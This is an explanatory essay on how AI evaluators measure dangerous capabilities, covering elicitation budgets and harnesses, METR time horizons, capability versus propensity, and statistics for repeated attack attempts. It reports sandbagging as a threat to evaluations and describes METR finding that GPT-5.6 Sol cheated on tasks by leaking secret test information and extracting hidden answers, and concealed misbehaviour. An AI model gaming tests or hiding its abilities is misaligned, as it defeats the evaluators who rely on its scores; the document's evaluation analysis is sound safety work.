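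Adding a method to H or money to B can raise the maximum but cannot lower it. The best result an evaluator finds is therefore a lower bound on the best that anyone could find. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, accepts this but objects that these tests are meant to establish an upper bound. The objection seems right, because a developer arguing that a model is below a capability threshold needs to know that nobody will get much more out of it, and a lower bound cannot establish this without an assumption about how much the evaluators missed.

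Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", makes that assumption harder to defend. The lower bound still holds if a model sandbags, but it may be far below the model's true capability, and test scores can't be used to measure the gap. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging among the areas for which the company is still working out threat models and evaluations.

The bound also applies only to true probabilities, not noisy estimates of them. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts, ten times each, on a model that succeeds half the time whatever the prompt. The chance that at least one prompt succeeds 7 or more times is about 85%, so the best observed score will usually overstate the model's true success rate. The evaluator can correct for this by choosing the prompt on one set of runs and measuring its success on a fresh set.

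### How far elicitation moves a score

If a different method or budget hardly changed a score, a developer could treat the lower bound as a good estimate. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested the effect of the budget by giving six models many more tokens than evaluators normally allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
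|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems and amounts to about one and a half more problems solved. The gains on the two software benchmarks may be small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. That would not explain HealthBench, where the score barely moved even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. Because the effect of a larger budget varies this much, no single correction will turn a low-budget score into a high-budget one.

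The most worrying result for dangerous capabilities comes from a separate set of 71 hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models tended to make better use of large token budgets, so an evaluator who keeps using the same small budget may underestimate each generation by more than the one before.

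The same experiments let models submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 9.3 points when the models got no feedback and 25.2 when they learned whether each answer was correct. Which condition is realistic depends on the threat. An intruder finds out immediately whether a stolen password works, while someone who asks for help with a weapon may have no safe way to check the advice. The gains also depended partly on the scoring rule, which counted a run as a success if any submission was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

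The program that connects a model to a task, often called a harness, can matter even more than the budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score compares how many actions a model takes with how many people take, so it is not a success probability, but elicitation affects it in the same way. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of dropping them, the same model scored 38.3%.

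OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a similar effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory. With the second harness, the model scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". More computation did not always help. With the standard harness, the model scored 35.2% at "none" and 17.5% at "low". This is why the formula takes the best result over all budgets up to B, rather than the result at B.

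Differences this large can invalidate a comparison. After Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the news site had made the same comparison.

ARC Prize still reports the standard result because it lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions. Harding and Sharadin would disagree that this is fair, since the same conditions can handicap some models more than others, as a darkened room does with examinees. They would test each model under the conditions that suit it best. Their approach is clearly better for danger thresholds, because an attacker has no reason to use a neutral harness. A developer who relied on one would have recorded 62.7% for a model that could reach 99.9%.

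### When the scoring rule decides the answer

The choice of success criterion can also change a result, by a factor of more than twenty in one recent evaluation.

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its collection of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any public model it had previously tested with the same kind of agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

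METR then calculated the time horizon under different rules for those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and discarding the runs left no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Harding and Sharadin's procedure of discarding runs where a model did something other than the task is sound in principle, but this case shows its practical weakness, because it removed much of the evidence the estimate depended on.

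Whether a run that cheats should count as a success depends on the goal. Someone who wants working software gains nothing from a program that passes the tests by copying the answers, so METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure is sensible for that purpose. For someone worried about hacking, a model that exploits a bug in its test environment to extract hidden files has demonstrated a relevant skill, although an evaluation program is probably an easier target than a well-run company network. A goal therefore has to specify the allowed means as well as the desired outcome. METR adds that cheating rates can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, so the success criterion and the elicitation method cannot be set entirely independently.

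METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, the most serious level in the company's policy. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but the test designed to measure the capability contributed little to it. The evidence was also not fully independent, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before METR published it. METR reports that their review did not change its conclusions.

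The difficulty is likely to grow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but a person has to judge the results of many open-ended tasks, and two judges may disagree about what is good enough.

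### Capability and propensity

Conditioning on trying separates two quantities that a plain success rate mixes together. For a harmful action that does damage only if it succeeds,

chance of harm = chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds, given that it tries

The first factor is propensity, or how often the model tries, and the second is capability, or how often its attempts succeed. Suppose companies use model A as an office agent. In one run out of 10,000 it tries to enter a system without permission, and 20% of those attempts succeed. The chance of a break-in is 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002 per run, or 20 in a million runs. Model B is four times as capable, with a success rate of 80%, but tries only once in 100,000 runs. Its chance is 0.00001 × 0.8 = 0.000008, or 8 in a million, so the more capable model causes less than half as many break-ins per run.

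The order changes if criminals are giving the instructions. Suppose they ask each model to attack 1,000 systems and each model complies 5% of the time. Model A breaks into 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 10 systems and model B into 40. If the criminals find a prompt that raises compliance to 90%, the totals become 180 and 720. Training a model to refuse lowers only its compliance rate, and that benefit disappears when someone gets round the refusals. This is a good reason to base misuse thresholds on capability. For a model that might act unasked, capability alone gives the worst case, in which the model always tries.

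The success probability that is multiplied by a model's propensity to try must be its probability of success on the occasions when it tries. Suppose model C works equally often in a poorly defended network, where an attack would succeed with probability 0.9, and a well-defended one, where it would succeed with probability 0.1. The model attacks once in 1,000 runs in the first and never in the second. Multiplying its average propensity, 0.0005, by the average success probability, 0.5, gives 0.00025. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.00045, nearly twice as high, because the model attacks only where it would usually succeed. Conversely, the estimate will be too high if the capability figure comes from an expert's best prompt and the model has no equally good prompt when acting on its own.

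Propensities can also affect the second factor. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives the example of a system that communicates well but is less likely to succeed at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate people. More skill generally helps, but many tendencies can do harm when they are either too strong or too weak. For example, a system can be so cautious that it turns down good bets or so reckless that it accepts bad ones. The paper therefore models the chance of success as high when a tendency lies within the band that a task allows, and falling off on both sides. The width of the band depends on the task. If a system that likes red has to choose between $100 in a red pot and $101 in a blue one, even a slight preference can lead it to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly.

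The researchers shifted the tendencies of six families of language models, using easy multiple-choice questions so that lack of skill would not affect the results. Tendencies estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and combining them with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone. The four tendencies included colour preference and risk aversion, which are very different from a willingness to attack computer networks. The experiment supports measuring tendencies separately from capabilities, but it does not show that anyone can yet measure the dangerous ones.

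METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol mainly tested capability, because METR thinks that limited capability does more than good behaviour to prevent a catastrophic loss of control over current models, though it expects this to change as models improve. METR also noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. It found this partly reassuring, since the incidents were fairly overt and OpenAI had noticed and reported them. If a future model showed far fewer such tendencies, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to hide them. A fall in the rate of observed attempts is therefore harder to interpret than a fall in the success rate among genuine attempts.

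Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, respond to this uncertainty by focusing on what people can control from outside the model. They treat capabilities and propensities as intrinsic factors that researchers do not yet understand well enough. Their recommendations concern where a system works, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do, all of which belong to the environment e in the notation used here. A company that gives model A no route to its payroll system lowers the chance of a successful break-in without having to learn how often the model would try. This protection fails if the model finds its own route or persuades somebody to provide one, and Stix and colleagues expect more capable systems to become better at such persuasion.

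## Success as a function of task difficulty

A model's average success rate at break-ins can fall because the break-ins became harder or because the model became worse at easy ones. For example, a company makes a break-in harder by giving the model no route to its payroll system. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by ordering the environments from easy to difficult and plotting the probability of success against difficulty. The curve shows where the model starts to fail and how quickly its success rate falls as difficulty increases.

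### From exam questions to agent curves

Designers of school examinations have long had the same problem, since a mark of 60% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the questions were. Their solution, item response theory, places each person's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. In its simplest form,

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

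where exp is the exponential function. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. With one unit more ability the chance is 73%, and with two units more it is 88%.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, apply the idea to AI systems. An agent characteristic curve shows one system's probability of success at each level of difficulty. If S_h(π) is the success probability of system π averaged over environments of difficulty h, and w(h) is the total weight of those environments, then

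C(π; w) = Σ w(h) S_h(π)

The curve S_h describes how the system does at each level, while w(h) describes how much each level counts.

In their example, an agent that learns by trial and error faces environments of increasing difficulty. Its mean success, the average score over all the test problems, is 0.28. Its capability, the area under the curve of success against difficulty, is 3.32. This area is in units of difficulty, so an agent that always succeeded up to difficulty 3.32 and always failed beyond it would have the same capability. If a tester doubled the size of the test by adding problems far too hard for the agent, the mean would fall to 0.14, but the capability would still be 3.32. This largely answers the objection in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that a capability should not change when a tester swaps easy mazes for hard ones.

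The area depends on the units of difficulty. If the tester doubles every difficulty value, the capability becomes 6.64. Stretching only part of the scale can change which of two agents has the larger area.

Two agents with equal areas can also have curves of different steepness, which Burden and Hernández-Orallo call generality. An agent with a steep curve succeeds at nearly every task up to some level of difficulty and almost none above it, while an agent with a flat curve fails at some easy tasks and succeeds at some difficult ones. A hospital would prefer the steep curve because its staff could tell which tasks are safe to hand over. A flat curve is arguably more worrying in a model that might attack networks, because the model would occasionally succeed against targets that look well beyond its ability.

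Describing success as a function of difficulty requires a sensible measure of difficulty. In a small grid world, Burden and Hernández-Orallo define an environment's difficulty as the probability that an agent moving at random fails to reach the goal. That definition can't distinguish between company networks, because an agent issuing random commands would almost never steal a database, so every network would have a difficulty of about 1. Item response theory can estimate difficulty from test results, but Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* that the estimates are relative to the group of systems tested. Adding new systems can change the scores of the old ones, which is awkward when developers release new models every month.

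### The time-horizon method

METR avoids this problem by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, the scale it used to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR's original paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), introduced the 50% time horizon to express AI capability in terms of human capability. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time people need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, and suggests that models have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing single steps.

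METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates the time humans need for each task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the completion times for successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours would give two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

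The model then makes six independent runs at each task, after METR has chosen a suitable agent program on a separate practice set. Reviewers check the runs for cheating and rescore them where necessary. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve of item response theory, to the results. If t is the human time and H is the 50% horizon, the curve is

odds of success = (H / t)^β

The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 and 99% to odds of 99. The exponent β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds are 1, a 50% chance of success. METR's 80% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 80%.

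The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it for the length of time a model can work alone. METR finds that models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A long task must also be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up.

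### Claude Opus 4.5 at four levels of reliability

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, then the longest on record, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models.

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of how success falls with length, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Success then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If the agent survives H minutes half the time, its success probability on a task of t minutes is 0.5^(t/H). For Opus 4.5, H is 289 minutes, and the length at which success falls to 80% is

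289 × log(0.8) / log(0.5) = 289 × 0.322 = 93 minutes

METR's figure is less than a third of that. The logistic curve that passes through both of METR's figures is therefore much flatter than the half-life curve. At 27 minutes the odds must be 4, so (289/27)^β = 4, which gives

β = log(4) / log(10.7) = 0.585

On the same curve, the 99% horizon is about 7 seconds. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, so 289/t = 99^(1/0.585), or roughly 2,600. Dividing 289 minutes by 2,600 gives 0.11 minutes.

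| Chance of success | Human time if the chance of failure per minute is constant | Human time on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 10% | 16 hours | 206 hours |

Success rates in actual use also fall more slowly with task length than the half-life model predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents were completing 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant chance of failure per minute, doubling the length of a task squares the success probability, so the rate for the longer tasks should have been about 21%. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because researchers may hand over a long task only when it looks suitable for an agent.

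One would expect a flat curve if the chance of failure per minute varies from task to task. The model then fails some short tasks, which lowers the 80% horizon, and does well on some long ones.

No data support the figure of 7 seconds, which comes entirely from assuming that the curve keeps the same shape between 27 minutes and a few seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. If errors in the test made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98% and never reach 99% at any task length.

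There is good reason to doubt that task difficulty for AI systems rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming this. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The extrapolation from 27 minutes to 7 seconds crosses this flat range. Even the 80% figure is at the edge of the range, where a small change in ability can change the horizon greatly.

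The 10% row matters more for danger thresholds, since an attacker who can try many times may accept a 10% success rate. The two models' estimates in that row differ by a factor of about thirteen, and METR's longest tasks are too short to show which is more accurate.

### How far the scale reaches

An evaluator can estimate a model's horizon only with tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. If the model completes nearly all the tasks, the results give a lower bound on its horizon but almost no upper bound. This had become a practical problem by early 2026. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task collection,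 Time Horizon 1.1, as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The choice of tasks also affects estimates well inside that limit. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models in January, when it introduced the enlarged collection. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11% and the one for GPT-5 by 55%, although neither model had changed. Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error, but a developer who had set a threshold in hours might have found GPT-5 below it in December and above it in January.

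Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review on METR's November 2026 update, says that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

Uncertainty in the human times is a separate problem that testing models on more tasks would not solve. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines this uncertainty. METR averages only successful human attempts, and accounting for failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks are harder than the averages suggest. METR sees a possible error in the other direction, since its testers lack the background knowledge of someone who does such work every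 day and probably take longer. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. For Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, that would put the 50% horizon anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours.

The growth rate of horizons is much better established than their level. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the error would vary with task length and could distort the trend too, but this possibility remains untested. METR's data are therefore more reliable for a forecaster predicting when horizons will grow tenfold than for a regulator determining whether a model's horizon has passed 8 hours.

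Some critics think results on the scale reveal little about performance outside the test. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human sample is small and biased and that the tasks are unrealistic. He draws on METR's own list of differences between the tasks and real work: a computer scores every task, no other agents take part, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. The last difference matters a great deal for network attacks, because an intruder who makes one easily detected mistake may lose access permanently.

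The gap may be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data on real research work to calculate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, but they are extrapolated from a general capability index rather than measured by testing the same models on METR's tasks. Some of the gap also comes from differences in the human times used for comparison, because an expert who knows a project can do in minutes what takes a newcomer hours. Naam reports estimates that this alone could account for a factor of up to ten, which would still leave a factor of three or four.

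The newcomer is probably the better comparison for an attack on an unfamiliar network, because an intruder also has to find out how everything works. Naam's figures still give reason not to read an 8-hour horizon as the ability to do any 8-hour job.

### What one curve hides

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it was expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every run for about a third, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

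If the model had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of tasks (2 × (1/2)^6). METR found that this happened on roughly two thirds of tasks. The 50% on the curve therefore mostly reflects what share of tasks of that length the model can do, and only partly how reliably it does them.

S_h(π) is itself an average over the environments at difficulty h, with weights that the notation does not show. Suppose a two-hour attack on a hospital's network belongs to the third of two-hour tasks that GPT-5 always completes. The curve gives a probability of 0.5, but the attack would succeed with probability 1. If the attack instead belongs to the third that the model always fails, trying again would not help the attacker, even though the curve still gives 0.5.

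The success rate of OpenAI's agents also varied by kind of work: 79% at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Those jobs may also differ in length, so the kind of work may not explain the whole spread. The differences are much larger across whole fields of work. METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and the spread would be wide even if every horizon doubled at the same rate. For this reason, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use, though with less reliable data than for software.

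### Several scales instead of one

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues give each system a profile with several abilities, and describe each task by how much of each ability it requires. They tested this on 68 entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programs look for rewards in a simulated three-dimensional arena, using 69 tasks in which the reward's size, distance and position were known. A distant reward requires more navigation, and a small one requires better eyesight.

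Their model compares each ability with the corresponding demand and turns the difference into a probability. It then multiplies the two results:

probability of success ≈ navigation performance × visual performance

with an allowance for random noise and for any preference for turning left or right. They multiply because skill at one part cannot make up for failure at the other. A program that cannot see the reward gains nothing from moving well. Suppose one program has a navigation performance of 0.9 and a visual performance of 0.2 on a task, and another has 0.3 and 0.6. Both succeed with probability 0.18, but making the reward larger would help the first program far more.

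Burden and colleagues infer abilities from results using Bayesian inference, which finds the ability levels that best explain a system's pattern of successes and failures. For example, a program that fails only when rewards are small probably has weak visual ability. The method needs results from only one system, so its scores do not change when new competitors are added. Among the 68 entrants, programs that were stronger in one of the two abilities tended to be stronger in the other, but several in the middle of the range were clearly better at one.

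The drawback of ability profiles is that somebody has to decide in advance which abilities matter, measure how much of each every task demands, and choose how they combine. That is feasible in an arena where difficulty depends mostly on distance and size. Nobody has an equally obvious list of abilities for breaking into a company, and a missing ability would show up only as noise. Profiles are useful for safety because they can reveal a weakness that someone else could compensate for. A model that is excellent at finding flaws in software but poor at deceiving employees may have a low success rate on complete attacks, yet be very dangerous when used by a criminal who is good at deception.

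Some commercial evaluators already use separate capability levels for separate skills. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes its procedure in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. It sorts its tests by difficulty, runs each one several times and calculates the success rate at each difficulty level. It then chooses a cut-off, such as 10%, and takes the difficulty at which the success rate crosses it as the model's capability level.

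Suppose a model succeeds on 100%, 95%, 60%, 15% and 5% of runs at levels 1 to 5. If straight lines connect these points, the curve crosses 10% halfway between levels 4 and 5, so the capability level at a 10% cut-off is 4.5. With a 50% cut-off, it would be about 3.2. A low cut-off makes sense for a dangerous skill, for the same reason that the 10% row mattered for Opus 4.5. Irregular offers the method as a framework and reports no test of whether the levels predict success in real attacks. The result also depends on how evaluators assign tests to levels, and Irregular prescribes no common scale, such as human time, for doing this.

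Irregular connects the levels to threats through combinations of minimum requirements. Each threat can have several combinations, and a model poses the threat if it fully meets any one of them. A model that can only write deceptive emails does not threaten a large corporate network by itself, but the risk rises sharply if it also has basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving from one machine to another.

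Combining levels in this way can overstate the danger when the cut-off is low. If an attack needs three skills, and the model has one try at each step with an independent 0.1 probability of success, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.001. If the model can keep retrying failed steps, the probability could be far higher. An evaluator who relies on separate skill levels therefore also needs to test some complete attacks.

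## From a few test runs to the odds over many attempts

Complete attacks are expensive to test, so evaluators rarely have more than a handful of results. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos Preview ten runs at "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. A real attacker may try far more than ten times and needs to succeed only once. To estimate that attacker's chances, an evaluator has to calculate a success probability from a few runs and then project it over a long campaign, and both calculations can be badly wrong.

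### What ten runs can establish

Claude Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The success probability appears to have doubled in a month.

Ten runs are too few to support that conclusion. A model with a success probability of 0.2 or 0.4 would also succeed three times in ten fairly often. The exact 95% interval is the range of success probabilities reasonably compatible with a result. For three successes in ten, it runs from the probability at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time to the probability at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The interval is about 7% to 65% for the April version and about 26% to 88% for the May version. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards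 at a success probability of 0.5, neither result would show which side of the threshold the model was on.

Fisher's exact test compares the two versions directly. Nine of the 20 runs succeeded, three with one version and six with the other. If the versions were equally good, nine successes would split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37), so luck could easily explain the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 0.3 to 0.6, the institute would need between 40 and 50 runs of each version.

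Even so, the newer version is probably better. It finished "Cooling Tower", the institute's other simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never finished it. The number of steps completed also gives more information than a pass or fail. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Steps are hard to convert into a success probability, however, because a small change in reliability at each step greatly changes the chance of completing them all. If the 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of its runs, and a 98.4% chance to finish 60%.

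Before Mythos Preview, no model had finished "The Last Ones". Opus 4.6 failed in all ten of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in all five of its runs with the full token budget. A record without a single success still permits a success probability well above zero. If the probability is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5%:

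(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) = log(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a slightly high limit when there are few runs, such as 30% for Opus 4.6, where the exact limit is 26%. The exact limit for Sonnet 4.5 after five failures is 45%, which is higher than the 30% that Mythos Preview achieved. Sonnet 4.5 completed fewer steps, which is good reason to think it was not the better attacker, but its five failures to finish are very weak evidence of that on their own.

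*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* uses the rule to decide when a problem is beyond a model. After 128 failures and no successes, the upper limit on the success probability is 3/128, or about 0.023, and the paper treats any lower probability as negligible. That is sensible in a study of how training changes a model, but a probability of 0.023 matters to an attacker who can try repeatedly, since 100 independent attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success.

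Ruling out a successful campaign can take a very large number of test runs. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that an attacker with B attempts has at most a chance ε of succeeding. For small probabilities, the campaign's chance of success is roughly B × p, where p is the chance per attempt, so p must be below ε/B. By the rule of three, the evaluator then needs about 3B/ε runs without a success. For 100 attempts and a 1% limit, that is 30,000 runs, or 3 trillion tokens at 100 million tokens per run.

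The same arithmetic applies to failures at useful tasks. An agent that has managed a power grid through 30 test runs without an error may still fail as often as one time in ten.

### At least one success, or success every time

Evaluators use two measures for repeated runs. For a single environment with independent runs,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p_e)^k

pass^k = (p_e)^k

pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. The first suits an attacker who can discard failures. The second suits a company that wants an agent to process refunds correctly every day. With a success probability of 0.3 and ten runs, pass@10 is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%, while pass^10 is about 6 in a million.

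To score a set of environments, an evaluator calculates pass@k or pass^k for each one and then takes the weighted average. Putting the average success probability into the formula instead gives a different answer, because the average doesn't show how success varies across environments. In each row below, a model's average success on a set of networks is 0.3.

| Success probabilities across the networks | One attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
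|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on every network | 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 0.6 on half of them, 0 on the rest | 30% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 1 on 30% of them, 0 on the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |

On the networks in the last row, a second attempt never succeeds where the first failed. An evaluator who has only the average cannot know which row applies, and so cannot calculate the odds for a campaign against one network. But for a given average, pass@k is highest and pass^k is lowest when every environment is equally difficult, so converting the average directly gives an upper limit on pass@k and a lower limit on pass^k.

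This problem arises only when the attacker keeps attacking the same target. A criminal who will take data from any company can attack ten different networks once each. If the criminal picks them at random according to the weights, the chance of at least one success is 97% in every row of the table. A spy who needs the files of one particular ministry has a 97%, 50% or 30% chance, depending on the spread. "Ten attempts" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whether the attacker needs to breach a particular network or any network.

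The usual way to estimate pass@k from test data avoids plugging in an observed success rate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the formulas, for an environment with c successes in n runs. Written with C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, they are

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

These formulas give the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success (pass@k) or only successes (pass^k). The April runs of Mythos Preview can be paired in 45 ways. Both runs failed in 21 of the pairs, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%. Both succeeded in 3 pairs, so pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the pass@k estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated evaluations. Calculating pass@2 directly from the observed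 success rate of 0.3 would give 51%, and this shortcut tends to be too low.

An unbiased estimate can still be very uncertain. The formula puts the April version's pass@10 at 100% because the only possible group of ten runs contains a success. The 95% interval for the success probability of a single run is more informative. It ranges from 7%, which gives a campaign of ten runs about a 50% chance of success, to 65%, which makes success almost certain. The formula gives no estimate for more than ten runs, because k cannot exceed n.

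The budget for each attempt matters as well as the number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) accounts for both with PASS@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts when each attempt may last T rounds of interaction with the environment. Some tasks require information that the model can get only by interacting for longer, so extra short attempts cannot substitute for a long one. Splitting 100 million tokens into ten runs of 10 million would give an attacker on "The Last Ones" more attempts, but possibly none long enough to reach the end. Performance on that network was still improving at the full 100 million tokens.

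None of these figures sets an upper limit on what a modified model could do. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out that pass@k describes repeated runs of the current model and neither predicts nor bounds its performance after further training.

### Ceilings and floors in current agents

Recent tests with repeated runs show that real agents are far from the first row of the table. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked the final state of the company's records, so an agent that refunded the wrong order failed even if its reply was polite.

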